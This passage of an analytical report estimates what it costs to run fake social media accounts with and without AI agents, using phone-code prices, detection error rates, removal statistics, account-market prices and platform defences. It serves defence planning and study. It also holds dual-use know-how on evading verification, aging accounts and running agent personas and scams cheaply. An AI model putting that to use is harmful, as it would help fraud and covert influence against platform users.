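Which cases become public also depends on what each platform discloses. In its most recent tests, NATO StratCom COE found that only TikTok gave detailed information about covert influence operations and how it acted against them. TikTok and Meta have both said this year that people are using AI to create accounts and content on their platforms. An equally large campaign on a platform that discloses less could remain unknown to the public.

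### How the accounts passed verification

According to the Times' sources, agents opened accounts on four large platforms, but no one has explained how they got past the phone checks. They may have bought verification codes, or the platforms may not have asked for a phone number every time.

Other cases offer more direct evidence, though not about agents. The Russian network that spent $27,600 on advertising registered its accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its invented people supposedly lived. In the French and Spanish network, some profiles seem to have come from account farms. An Iranian network aimed at African countries used proxies and separate, clean devices so that its accounts would not be obviously connected. An operator has to buy all of these things whether a person or an agent runs the account.

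These costs are small for a network of a few dozen accounts. At the average price of $0.26 for a code on a US number, 35 successful verifications would cost $9.10. Even if only 21% of attempts worked and the buyer paid for every failure, the codes would cost about $43. The operators of the Iranian network also hid their location by using only US and Canadian addresses. At the invented rate used earlier, 6 cents per account per day for residential traffic, that would cost about $380 over six months, far more than the phone codes.

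## Removing accounts and cutting what they earn

After an account is registered, a platform can still make it unprofitable by removing it sooner, which shortens its lifetime, L, or by reducing its daily earnings, v.

Halving an account's lifetime, L, doubles its entry cost per day, because the operator spreads the same cost over half as many days. The more the account cost to begin with, the more money this adds to the operator's daily costs.

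| Entry cost | 60-day life | 30-day life | 15-day life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10, about one phone code for X | 0.2 cents a day | 0.3 cents | 0.7 cents |
| $0.60, as in the first made-up example | 1 cent | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| $5, with a rented person | 8 cents | 17 cents | 33 cents |
| $298, a typical asking price on Instagram | $4.97 | $9.93 | $19.87 |

Removing a ten-cent account after 15 days instead of 30 adds a third of a cent to its daily cost. To add 5 cents a day, the platform would have to remove the account within about two days. For an account that needed a rented person, removal after 15 days instead of 30 adds 17 cents a day, so faster removal raises costs most on platforms that have already made accounts expensive.

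The timing of removal matters as well as an account's average lifetime. A seller of likes earns from the first day, so each day cut from an account's life reduces the seller's income. A scammer who needs ten days to win someone's trust earns nothing if the account is removed on day nine, but loses very little if it is removed on day eleven.

Removing each account as soon as it looks suspicious also lets the operator work out which action gave it away. A platform that waits and removes a whole network at once reveals less, but every account stays active longer. The people behind the network usually remain. Meta reports that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, suddenly stopped on its platforms earlier this year and came back a month later with the same tactics, along with several smaller campaigns.

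### How platforms find fake accounts

Platforms look at what an account posts, how it behaves, what equipment it shares with other accounts and whether it acts together with them. AI agents affect some of these signals much more than others.

| Evidence | What an agent can disguise | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Repeated text and stock phrases | The link, product or cause the account has to promote |
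| Behaviour | Fixed schedules and identical clicks | Contacting far more strangers than most people do |
| Infrastructure | Very little | Shared phone numbers, devices, addresses and payment cards |
| Coordination | Identical wording and timing | Shared targets and goals |

Writing new wording for every comment adds little cost. In the earlier low-cost case, a cheap open-weight model could write and post a comment for 0.16 cents. Hiding the operator's goal among filler posts costs more. If nine posts in ten are filler, each useful post costs 1.6 cents. That is still cheap, but each account delivers only a tenth as many useful posts, so the operator needs ten times as many accounts to keep up its output and has to pay the entry cost on all of them.

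Meta argues that platform defences are still the main bottleneck for operations that use AI, because behavioural and technical signals work however convincing the content is. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its cases mostly fit, and it expects the advantage to shrink as agents improve. One case was a network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as animal rescues and other charities. The accounts hardly needed to follow or message anyone, because their distressing videos spread on their own. Many donors never realised they had lost money, so they had no reason to report it.

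Neither a charity appeal nor a payment link in a profile looks suspicious on its own. These operators were linked by parallel appeals for the same invented causes, which sometimes used the same animals or footage on many accounts. Meta now searches for the combination of a request for donations, an off-platform payment link and signs of coordination. An agent could write each appeal differently, but the operators would still need a way to receive the money.

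Some of the most useful leads come from outside the platform. A US centre that coordinates elder-fraud cases gave Meta a set of email addresses, which led it to more than 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts run mostly from Ghana and Nigeria. Most of the accounts' activity on the platforms was preparation, so Meta would have had little evidence for finding them without the addresses. Another partner shared a set of advertising accounts, which led to a network of over 10,000 Facebook assets aimed at older Americans.

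Outsiders who can see only public profiles find far fewer links between accounts. Beluri and colleagues tried to link 11,457 accounts for sale by matching names, descriptions, email addresses, phone numbers and websites. Only 543 of them, or 4.7%, matched another account, and the largest group of matching accounts had 46. The rest may be unrelated, or they may share a device or a phone number that only the platform can see.

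#### Recognising text from a model

A platform could also try to detect text written by a language model. But this is weak evidence that an account is fake, because many honest people use AI to translate or tidy up their posts.

Detectors also go out of date quickly. A detector might catch 90% of fake accounts when tested on accounts run by the same AI models it was trained on. But an operator can switch to a newer model in minutes, and the catch rate could then fall a long way without the platform noticing, because missed accounts don't appear in the platform's figures. A sensible test would therefore exclude some models from training and report the error rate on those separately.

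Private conversations are harder still, as Gressel and colleagues found when they tried moderation tools on romance scams.

### When the detector is wrong

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has a million active accounts and a detector that catches 90% of the fake ones. The table shows how many of the accounts it flags are really fake.

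| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes caught | Honest users flagged, 1% error | Flags that are right | Flags that are right, 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 47% |

The detector is the same in every row. A platform looking for fake accounts of any kind might be in the first row, but one looking only for accounts run by agents could easily be in the last, where eleven in twelve flagged accounts belong to honest people. If a new model cut the catch rate in the middle row from 90% to 30%, the detector would still flag 9,900 honest users, and only 23% of its flags would be correct.

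Requiring a second, unrelated signal greatly reduces the number of honest users wrongly flagged. Suppose a check for shared devices also catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. If the two checks' errors are independent, requiring both signals catches 810 of the 1,000 fakes in the last row and flags only about 100 honest users, so 89% of the flagged accounts are fake. In practice the errors will overlap. For example, relatives who share an old phone may also use the same translation app, and both checks would flag them.

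Meta's published error figures cover its enforcement as a whole, not fake accounts specifically. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the company's measure of over-enforcement, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much lower because it is a share of everything people post, and Meta removes only a small part of that. The same report notes that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

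Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's systems were deleting real Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that often the only way to appeal was through more AI. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has for the first time taken up how it disables accounts.

Deleting flagged accounts can also cost honest users more than it costs the operators of fake ones. In the first row of the table, replacing all 45,000 fakes at 60 cents each would cost their operators $27,000. If the 9,500 honest users valued their accounts at only $50 each, they would lose $475,000. This is a good reason to follow a flag with something milder than deletion, such as a liveness check. Written appeals are less useful for separating the two groups, because an agent can write a heartfelt appeal for well under a cent.

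### What removal figures measure

In July 2026, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, objecting to using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop". Montti's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) reports that X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours.

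Bier's complaint is about automation rather than false identity, so some of the 42,000 accounts may have belonged to real people who used software to write their replies. The cost of the removals is also hard to estimate. New phone codes for 42,000 X accounts would cost about $4,200 at average prices. If the accounts had an audience, and each cost $17 to replace, the median asking price for an X account in the study by Beluri and colleagues, the total would be $714,000.

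A month later, X announced that it had found about 200,000 linked accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of them had posted about the effect of American data centres on electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no figures for reach and didn't say what the rest were doing. They could have been waiting to be sold, like the 575,000 dormant accounts on Facebook, or working for other customers. The total is therefore much better evidence of how many accounts someone could register than of what the data-centre campaign involved.

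Meta's totals are far larger. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) reported acting against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) also estimated what share of daily users were fake. Social Media Today gives the estimates for earlier in the year, the first of which is a share of monthly users. The first removal figure below is an annual total of 3.5 billion minus the figures for the other three quarters. According to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*, an advertising trade body calculated that total from Meta's data.

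| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts actioned | Estimated share of users |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 1.0 billion | 3% |
| Second | 687 million | 4% |
| Third | 692 million | 4% |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% |

Removals fell by a third between the first and second quarters and rose by more than half between the third and fourth, but the estimated share of fake accounts rose both times. Removals alone are therefore an unreliable measure of the size of the problem.

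Removal totals don't show how long fake accounts last once they get past the first few minutes, which is what an operator cares about. If Facebook had two billion daily users and 5% were fake, it would have 100 million fake accounts. At 1.1 billion removals a quarter, Meta removes about 12 million a day, so in a steady state the average fake account would last about eight days. But if 99% of those removals happened within minutes of registration, the remaining 120,000 accounts a day would have to last more than two years on average to keep 100 million in place.

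Meta also told the committee that it had found 99.9% of the accounts before any user reported them. That percentage covers only accounts Meta acted on, so it excludes fake accounts that neither Meta nor any user noticed.

Counts for particular kinds of abuse are somewhat more informative because they show what the accounts were for. On 4 December, Meta (2026) announced that in three months it had removed over 1.8 million accounts suspected of sextortion (blackmail with intimate pictures). The day before, however, the European Commission (2026) had preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act for failing to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

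### Agents with a real user behind them

Until recently, platforms usually wanted to remove the automation they detected. That is changing because ordinary people now have agents too. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the US and Canada in six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

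An account that Dots operates for its owner isn't fake, because the stated holder exists and controls it. But a detector that looks for automation may not distinguish it from an account in a spam network. Suppose 1% of those Muse users, or 100,000 people, let an agent post for them on a platform that also has 42,000 abusive chatbots. If the detector flags all of these accounts, about 70% of them will belong to people using a product as its maker intended.

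X objects to the automation itself, at least when no person is involved in the reply. That rule is simple, and it protects people who want to talk to people. But X would also have to remove honest users who let their agents post unchecked replies, and it may be hard to tell them from users who check the drafts first.

The other approach is to let agents identify themselves. The simplest way is a label on the profile, which shows other users that they are dealing with an agent but relies on the owner's honesty. A platform can learn more through delegated access, in which the user logs in and grants the agent a digital token that permits certain actions, such as reading messages but not sending them. The platform can see which service holds the token, limit how much that service does, and cancel the token without locking the user out.

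An agent that uses websites through a browser can sign each request with a secret key held by its developer. The developer publishes a matching public key, which the website uses to check the signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the website's operator can tell whose software sent the request, but not what the user wants the software for.

Spammers won't volunteer to identify their agents, and an operator with an open-weight model can run it in a normal browser without disclosing it. Identification still helps indirectly, by removing honest agents from the accounts under suspicion. If 90% of the 100,000 people in the example used identified agents, only 10,000 would still be flagged alongside the 42,000 abusive accounts, and the share of correct flags would rise from 30% to 81%.

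For that to work, honest users need a good reason to take part, such as fewer CAPTCHAs and higher limits on activity. If a platform showed labelled posts to fewer people, many users would switch the label off.

Operators could also sign up for identified agents. At $20 a month, an agent that may run only one account per platform costs 67 cents a day, more than the 50 cents a day that the conversational account in the earlier example earns. If the developer let one subscription run a hundred accounts, the cost per account would fall below a cent a day. AI companies set this sharing cap, so platforms would have to decide which companies' caps to trust.

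### What accounts sell for

An account with an audience costs far more than a new one, so its price gives some idea of what buyers expect to earn. The figures below come from the 38,253 listings that Beluri and colleagues collected in 2024.

| Platform | Median asking price | Median advertised followers | Inactive when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 | 76,050 | 6% |
| X | $17 | 3,077 | 19% |
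| Instagram | $298 | 26,998 | 46% |
| TikTok | $755 | 20,807 | 48% |
| YouTube | $759 | 25,700 | 5% |

The columns cover different sets of accounts. Only 40% of listings gave a follower count, and only 30% showed which account was for sale, so dividing price by followers would be misleading, especially for Facebook. Sellers may also exaggerate. Among the TikTok accounts the researchers could look up, the median had one follower.

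These are asking prices, and some seem higher than buyers would pay. Only 345 listings, each priced above $20,000, accounted for $38 million of the $64 million total, so the medians are more useful. The median Instagram account was listed at $298, about 3,000 times the price of the phone code needed to register a new one, so nearly all of its price reflects its audience and history.

A buyer who expects to keep that account for 180 days needs it to earn $1.66 a day above its running costs to break even. If the platform removes it after 90 days, the buyer needs $3.31 a day. Sellers of 164 accounts claimed a monthly income, with a median of $136, or about $4.50 a day. At that rate, a buyer would recover the typical Instagram price in 66 days and the typical TikTok price in 167, if the sellers' claims are true.

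The last column is only a rough guide to L because Beluri and colleagues count every inactive account as a success for the platform, although some owners may have deleted or renamed theirs. TikTok and YouTube accounts cost almost the same, even though TikTok accounts were nearly ten times as likely to be inactive, so removal risk clearly isn't the only thing that affects price.

Platforms can look for signs that an account has been sold, because a new person, usually in a different place, suddenly takes over. Beluri and colleagues recommend watching for changes of location or network address, rapid growth in followers, and visits that arrive from account marketplaces. People who move house or sell a real business will sometimes show the same signs. The platform could ask the new user to verify and hold back the account's reach until they do, which would take those people a little time but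 deny the buyer of a $298 account the reach they had paid for.

### Limiting what an account can earn

A platform can lower v without removing an account. It can show the account's posts to fewer people, delete its likes, stop paying it or charge it for posting. Most of these steps are easier to reverse than removing the account, so the platform can take them on weaker evidence.

Meta did this on a large scale in the first half of 2025. Akintaro (2025), in *Meta cracks down on Facebook content fraud*, reported action against around 500,000 accounts for spammy behaviour or fake engagement. Many of them lost the right to earn money from their posts and had their reach cut, according to Odeh (2025), in *Meta removes 500,000 Facebook accounts for aiding fraud*. (Both headlines speak of deleting or removing the accounts, which would have made the other penalties unnecessary, so Meta probably deleted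 only some of them.)

#### Advertising income

Withholding ad revenue only hurts accounts that depend on it, so a scammer or a political campaign would lose nothing. On the marketplaces that Beluri and colleagues studied, 1,020 sellers said how their accounts made money, and about 480 of them mentioned advertising or paid memberships. Others had different sources, including one seller who offered to teach the buyer how to sell posts and reposts to cryptocurrency projects, which pay the account holder directly.

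#### Reach of new accounts

Limiting the reach of new accounts affects all of these operators. Suppose an account earns nothing for its first d days, and the platform removes accounts at a constant daily rate that gives an average life of L days. The share of its life that an average account spends earning is then:

earning share = e^(−d/L)

With a 30-day limit, the share is 37% for accounts that last 30 days on average and 85% for those that last 180 days, so the limit does little against operators who are good at staying hidden.

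It works best together with faster removal. The conversational account in the earlier example brings in 50 cents a day and costs 12 cents.

| | Average daily income | Daily cost | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day life, no limit | 50 cents | 12 cents | 38 cents |
| 15-day life, no limit | 50 cents | 14 cents | 36 cents |
| 30-day life, 30-day limit | 18 cents | 12 cents | 6 cents |
| 15-day life, 30-day limit | 7 cents | 14 cents | −7 cents |

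Halving the lifetime alone costs the operator 2 cents a day. With the limit in place, it turns a profit into a loss.

If the platform counts idle days toward lifting the limit, a farm can wait out the month almost for free. Farms already age their accounts, and Twitter suspended few of the dormant ones in the 2013 study. A platform could count only days of normal activity, but a cheap agent can supply that for about 3.6 cents a day, or $1.08 a month. That is still ten times the price of a phone code for X, and each day of activity gives the platform something to examine. Under either rule, the limit would also restrict honest new users for their first month.

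#### Posting fees

A fee reduces profit just as lowering v does, but by raising costs. A fee of $1 a month, or 3.3 cents a day, would wipe out the 2-cent daily profit of an account that only clicks "like" but take only a small part of the conversational account's profit. Even $8 a month would leave the conversational account with a profit of 11 cents a day.

An annual fee that users pay up front costs fake account operators more per day than it costs honest users, because operators have to pay again for each account they replace. An honest person who pays $1 and stays all year pays 0.3 cents a day. An operator whose accounts last 30 days pays 3.3 cents a day for each one. The gap grows as the platform removes fake accounts faster.

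Charging per post would hurt sellers of comments most. They received about 0.7 cents per comment in the 2025 advert test, so a one-cent fee would exceed their revenue from each comment. People who post a lot would pay too, and people without a bank card might be unable to post. A paid account could also look more trustworthy to other users, which would raise the operator's v.

#### Payment checks

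Accounts that must pay a fee need a payment method, and a card is one more thing they may share. A platform that allowed only one account per card would force an operator to find a new card for each account. The million card details in the British SIM farm case suggest that stolen cards are plentiful, but a stolen card can stop working at any time.

Scam advertisers have to pay for their ads, so checks on advertisers reach the accounts with the most money behind them. The European Commission suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts* reports that Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad income by the end of 2026, up from 70%. The remaining 10% is meant for low-risk businesses, such as a local ice-cream shop. A fake account posing as such a business would presumably fall into this group too,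 at least until it changed its advertisement.

Other companies can cut off the money later in the process. In a joint operation in May 2026, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups linked to scams, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million. The frozen money comes to about $2 for each item Meta removed, many times the price of a phone code for a new Facebook account.

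### What a persuasive account is worth

Political campaigns are the hardest case, because their v depends on what a sponsor would pay to change someone's opinion. Two experiments from 2026 help set limits on v, although neither studied fake accounts.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is closer to fraud because it measures money. If the same ratio held for scams, an account that earned 50 cents a day with a person writing could earn almost $1.50 with an agent. But scammers, unlike canvassers, choose their targets and lie to them, so the real ratio could be quite different.

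Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reached a much less alarming result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

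At 50 replies a day, the cheap open-weight model costs 11 cents per conversation per day. At that rate, one day of open argument would cost about half a cent for each point of opinion change, while eight weeks of covert argument would cost $6 per point. If a sponsor would pay 5 cents to move one person by one point, an open conversation is worth $1.05 and a covert relationship is worth 5 cents. Spread over eight weeks, that 5 cents comes to less than a tenth of a cent a day, which is less than any fake account costs to run.

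It is unclear which of the two a fake account resembles. It hides who is speaking but can argue openly. People may trust someone who appears to be a neighbour more than a chatbot, or they may ignore a stranger who wants to discuss economic policy. Most strangers online will never reply, unlike participants who have agreed to take part in an experiment. Any change in opinion may also fade after the conversation ends.

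If only one stranger in a hundred gets into a full conversation, and each opening message takes one model call, the operator's cost per point rises only from half a cent to about 1.5 cents. But to have one such conversation a day, the account has to write to a hundred strangers a day, which few real people do. If the platform let new accounts contact only five strangers a day, the account would get one full conversation every 20 days. Even if each conversation earned the full 21 points, the account would be worth about 5 cents a day to the sponsor, less than half the daily cost of the conversational account in the earlier example.

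## Attacker costs with agents, and which defences still pay

Prices for phone numbers, labour and computation make it possible to estimate what a whole operation costs before and after agents. Suppose three operators each keep 1,000 accounts active. One sells likes, one runs invented political commentators, and one runs romance scams on a messaging app.

### Three operations of 1,000 accounts

When a table cell has two figures, the first is for a cheap case and the second for an expensive one. "Measured" means that someone observed the figure since mid-2024, "dated" means an older observation, and "assumed" means a guess.

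| Input | Likes | Personas | Scams | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | $0.08 | $0.10 or $0.26 | $1.02 or $3.00 | Measured |
| Other costs of each attempt | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 | Assumed |
| Attempts that succeed | 90% or 21% | 90% or 21% | 90% or 21% | Measured, but only on Facebook |
| Account lifetime in days | 180 or 11 | 180 or 30 | 180 or 30 | 11 measured, others assumed |
| Network traffic per day | Included below | 1 or 6 cents | 1 or 6 cents | Assumed |
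| Running cost per day before agents | 1 cent | $0.70 or $4.40 | $1.60 or $4.00 | Likes assumed, others dated |
| Running cost per day with agents | 1 cent | 3.6 or 62 cents | 24 or 72 cents | Token prices measured, workloads assumed |

The 11-day lifetime is based on VKontakte's removal of 96% of the accounts in the NATO centre's 2025 test within five weeks. The estimates assume that each persona posts ten times a day and that human-written posts cost 7 cents each, the least that Cyber Front Z paid, or 44 cents, Musser's average. The scam wages are the earlier estimates for a worker with 15 or 10 phones. If that worker handles 30 conversations, each account has two or three, and the cheap open-weight model costs 10.8 cents a day per conversation. The agent figures also include 2 or 40 cents for a supervisor.

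In the expensive scam case, for example, each attempt costs $3.02, including a US WhatsApp number. Because 21% of attempts succeed, a working account costs $14.38, or 48 cents a day over 30 days. Traffic adds 6 cents a day. The total is $4.54 a day with a worker and $1.26 with an agent.

| Daily cost of 1,000 accounts | Before, cheap | With agents, cheap | Before, expensive | With agents, expensive |
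|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | $11 | $11 | $53 | $53 |
| Personas | $711 | $47 | $4,504 | $720 |
| Scams | $1,616 | $252 | $4,539 | $1,263 |

Agents cut the cost of personas by 84–93% and the cost of scams by 72–84%, but they save sellers of likes nothing. According to COTSI, €10 bought 10,000 likes in 2022, or about a tenth of a cent each, so an account that delivers 50 likes a day earns about 5 cents. Delivering those likes with an agent would cost about 8 cents, compared with 1 cent for a script.

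These ranges are wide, and the most expensive agent-run personas cost about as much as the cheapest ones run by people, mainly because supervision is expensive. The scam figures leave out the senior staff who handle the money. Nobody has published success rates for WhatsApp registrations, so the 21% in the expensive case could be very wrong.

### Why entry costs matter more but deter less

Suppose an account's entry cost is 2 cents a day and a person runs it for 50 cents a day. If a platform doubles the entry cost, the total rises about 4%, from 52 cents to 54. If an agent runs the account for 2 cents a day, the same change raises the total 50%, from 4 cents to 6.

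The three operations follow the same pattern, but mostly much more weakly. The next table shows how much each total would rise if the entry cost doubled.

| | Before, cheap | With agents, cheap | Before, expensive | With agents, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 6% | 6% | 81% | 81% |
| Personas | 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Scams | 0.4% | 3% | 11% | 38% |

Phone codes for most platforms are so cheap that doubling their price hardly affects an account that lasts for months. The effect is large only where numbers are expensive or accounts die young. Telegram may be one such place. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2024) found that more than half of the propaganda accounts it followed were active for less than a day. At the average Telegram price of 89 cents, an account that lasts one day has an entry cost of about a dollar a day, more than 20 times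 what the cheapest agent and its traffic cost. (The study measured the time between an account's first and last observed message, so some of these accounts may have survived unused.)

A large percentage increase in costs can still be a weak deterrent. In the example above, doubling the entry cost adds 2 cents a day whether a person or an agent runs the account. If the account brings in 60 cents a day, an operator who employs a person loses a quarter of the profit, which falls from 8 cents to 6. With an agent, the profit falls from 56 cents to 54. Entry costs are a larger share of an agent-run operation's costs, but raising them does less to stop it because the operator can use the money saved on labour to buy more expensive accounts.

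The extra 2 cents deters only operators whose accounts earn little more than they cost. Sellers of likes are the clearest example, since their 1,000 accounts earn about $50 a day and cost $53 in the expensive case. Competition could put sellers of comments in the same position, but probably not scammers. One victim's loss of $20,000 would cover the costs of the cheap scam operation for 12 days when people run it and 79 days when agents do.

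### How the market may respond

#### Demand for numbers and accounts

Cheaper labour lets an operator pay more for an account. The limit is (v − o) × L, the daily profit before entry costs multiplied by the account's lifetime. The conversational account in the earlier example would not be worth having even for free if a person ran it. With an agent, it would make 40 cents a day before entry costs, so an operator could pay up to $12 for an account that lasts 30 days, about 120 times the price of a phone code for X.

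Operators who could not make money before will therefore want accounts. The number of codes they need depends on how long the accounts last. An operation that keeps 1,000 accounts active must replace 33 a day if they last 30 days on average, and 17 a day if they last 60. If agents doubled both the number of active accounts and their lifetime, vendors would sell no more codes than they do now once the new accounts were set up.

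The effect on prices depends on supply. Suppose operators want 10% more codes whatever the price. If vendors supply only 2% more for each 10% rise in price, the price has to rise by about 50% to meet that demand, but if they supply 40% more, it has to rise by only 2.5%. Supply looks ample for X, which is among the platforms with the largest stocks of codes, and for British and American numbers, of which vendors hold millions, according to the University of Cambridge. Any price rise should be largest for local WhatsApp and Telegram numbers, especially in countries such as Japan where SIM cards are hard to get in bulk.

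Phones can become the bottleneck once language models make conversation cheap. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to pose as potential victims and keep scammers talking. The researchers created 37 personas but had a limited supply of phones, so they designed some of the personas to share a WhatsApp account. Scam operations that use agents will presumably face the same shortage.

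Demand for established accounts was growing before agents were capable enough to be the cause. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings on one marketplace, compared with 3,112 in a study from 2019–21. Sellers were asking $366.7 million in total, or about $14,400 per listing, but the 1,590 sales with a published price averaged about $730. Cheap accounts may sell more often, and many sales happen in private, but the gap is a reason to distrust totals based on asking prices. If agents increase demand for established accounts, completed sales should show it first.

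#### Smaller buyers

At the cheap-case rates, 50 personas cost about $36 a day when people run them and $2.30 when agents do. A local council candidate or a shopkeeper in a dispute with a neighbouring shop could afford that. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that a language model could debate everyone in an American town of up to 50,000 people for around $50, if they could all be reached online. It points out that turnout in local council elections is only about 15%, so an operator could achieve more by encouraging sympathetic people to vote than by changing minds.

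A buyer no longer needs much skill either. Marcus's *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* describes a venture-backed company that advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". Small buyers will probably be careless and easy to catch one at a time. Catching them all is harder for a platform, because hundreds of unrelated 50-account operations share fewer phones and addresses than one operation of the same total size, unless they all use the same supplier.

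#### Longer-lived accounts

If agents behave enough like people to double an account's lifetime, they offset a doubling of its price. A $1 account that lasts 30 days and a $2 account that lasts 60 both cost 3.3 cents a day. Longer lifetimes would be the most damaging response for defenders, because they weaken every check that platforms carry out only once. They aren't certain, since accounts that share a model may also be easier to recognise.

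Some automated accounts already last once they pass the initial checks. *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) describes attempts to run a test bot on several platforms. Instagram suspended the first three accounts, but the fourth passed a one-time check and then kept running automatically. In the formula, s was about 25% and L was long, though four accounts are too few for a reliable rate.

Some operations don't need long-lived accounts. In one conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues describe, the scammer asked to move from the social network Truth Social to another messenger after five days and only 12 messages, then pushed a trading app on day 12. If the social network had removed the scammer's account after a week, the conversation would already have moved to the other messenger.

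### Comparing the defences

The table spreads one-off costs over an account that lasts 30 days. The prices come from earlier calculations, so their reliability varies with the inputs.

| Defence | Added attacker cost per account-day | Burden on an honest user | Platform's cost | Do better agents erode it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | 0.002 cents (dated) | About 18 seconds each time | Unknown | Yes, almost completely |
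| Phone check | 0.3–3.4 cents (measured) | Having a phone number | About 5 cents per text | No |
| Cap of one account per number | 0–0.4 cents (dated) | None for most people, but families may share a phone | Unknown | No |
| Device attestation | 1.7–40 cents (assumed) | None with a recent phone, exclusion without one | Unknown | Slightly |
| Liveness check | 0.04 cents, or 3.3 cents if each account needs a new person at $1 (assumed) | 23 seconds and a 5% chance of refusal | Unknown | Yes for forged faces, no for hired people |
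| Personhood credential | 1.7 cents to $1 (reported asking prices) | Enrolment, loss of privacy, exclusion of some people | Unknown | Not if people enrol in person |
| Detection, with removal after 15 days instead of 30 | 0.3–17 cents (assumed) | Risk of a wrongful ban | Unknown | Partly |
| Limited reach for the first 30 days | 32 cents of lost income (assumed) | A month with a small audience | Unknown | Partly |

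#### What platforms pay

Platforms rarely publish what their defences cost, so the figure for texts comes from the Center for Global Development, which found a median bulk price of $5.33 per 100 messages for phones without internet access. Large platforms may negotiate lower prices, and rates vary by country. At the median price, a platform spends about 5 cents on a text to make someone who buys a Facebook code spend 8 cents, and it also pays for texts to honest users. Fraud adds to the cost. Twilio (2026), which sends verification texts for other companies, warns customers that they must pay for fraudulent traffic to some countries if they turn off its default protection.

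Removing fake accounts may also reduce a platform's income. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue. A platform could therefore have little reason to use a defence even if it works.

#### Who bears the cost

A high price alone is a poor defence because it can also burden legitimate users. Maleki and colleagues cite an old finding by Laurie and Clayton that requiring every email sender to do some computation would not stop spam. Spammers could use hijacked machines, so any requirement demanding enough to stop them would also burden legitimate senders.

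As with annual fees, honest users can spread a one-off cost over more days than attackers can. They lose this advantage if fake accounts also last for years, so every entry check depends on the platform removing fake accounts.

Removing accounts raises the attacker's costs under some checks but not others. If each attested phone can support one account at a time, the $60 phone in the earlier example costs 8 cents a day however often the platform removes the accounts on it. If each phone can support only five accounts in total, halving the average account's lifetime raises the cost from 40 cents a day to 80. The limit on total accounts is therefore the stronger defence, though it causes trouble for buyers of second-hand phones.

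#### Combinations

The conversational account in the earlier example makes a profit of 38 cents a day. Requiring one attested phone per active account reduces that to about 30 cents, and a 30-day limit on a new account's reach alone reduces it to 6 cents. Together they produce a loss of about 2 cents a day, because the operator has to pay for the phone while the account earns nothing. An honest newcomer with a recent phone would lose only a month of full reach.

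This combination suits a platform where new users mainly read at first. It would be a bad choice for a marketplace, where new sellers need customers straight away. It would also shut out people without a suitable phone unless the platform offered an alternative. It would fail against a scammer who earns several dollars per account per day, because stopping them takes a very expensive credential or a way to block the payment.

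Low caps on sharing are still worth having because most honest users never notice them and agents don't weaken them. CAPTCHAs are now hard to justify except on sites with no other defence.

Requiring real phones protects less than the prices suggest if suppliers share the phones among many customers. The company Marcus describes says it uses physical devices and imitates "natural user interaction" on them.

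Once a scam has begun, systems like the one Spokoyny and colleagues built could waste scammers' time by posing as victims. Agents also weaken this defence, because they make the wasted time less expensive. At the earlier rates, a 28-day conversation costs a scam operation $22 with its lower-paid workers and about $3 with the cheap model. The conversations are still valuable because they can reveal payment accounts and fake trading apps, which can lead investigators to the people behind a scam.

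### AI swarms and the sceptics

Calculations like these have led some researchers to expect much more manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues (*Science*, January 2026) define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities, work towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms. Two of these researchers, Yara Kyrychenko and Sander van der Linden, also helped build the Cambridge price index.

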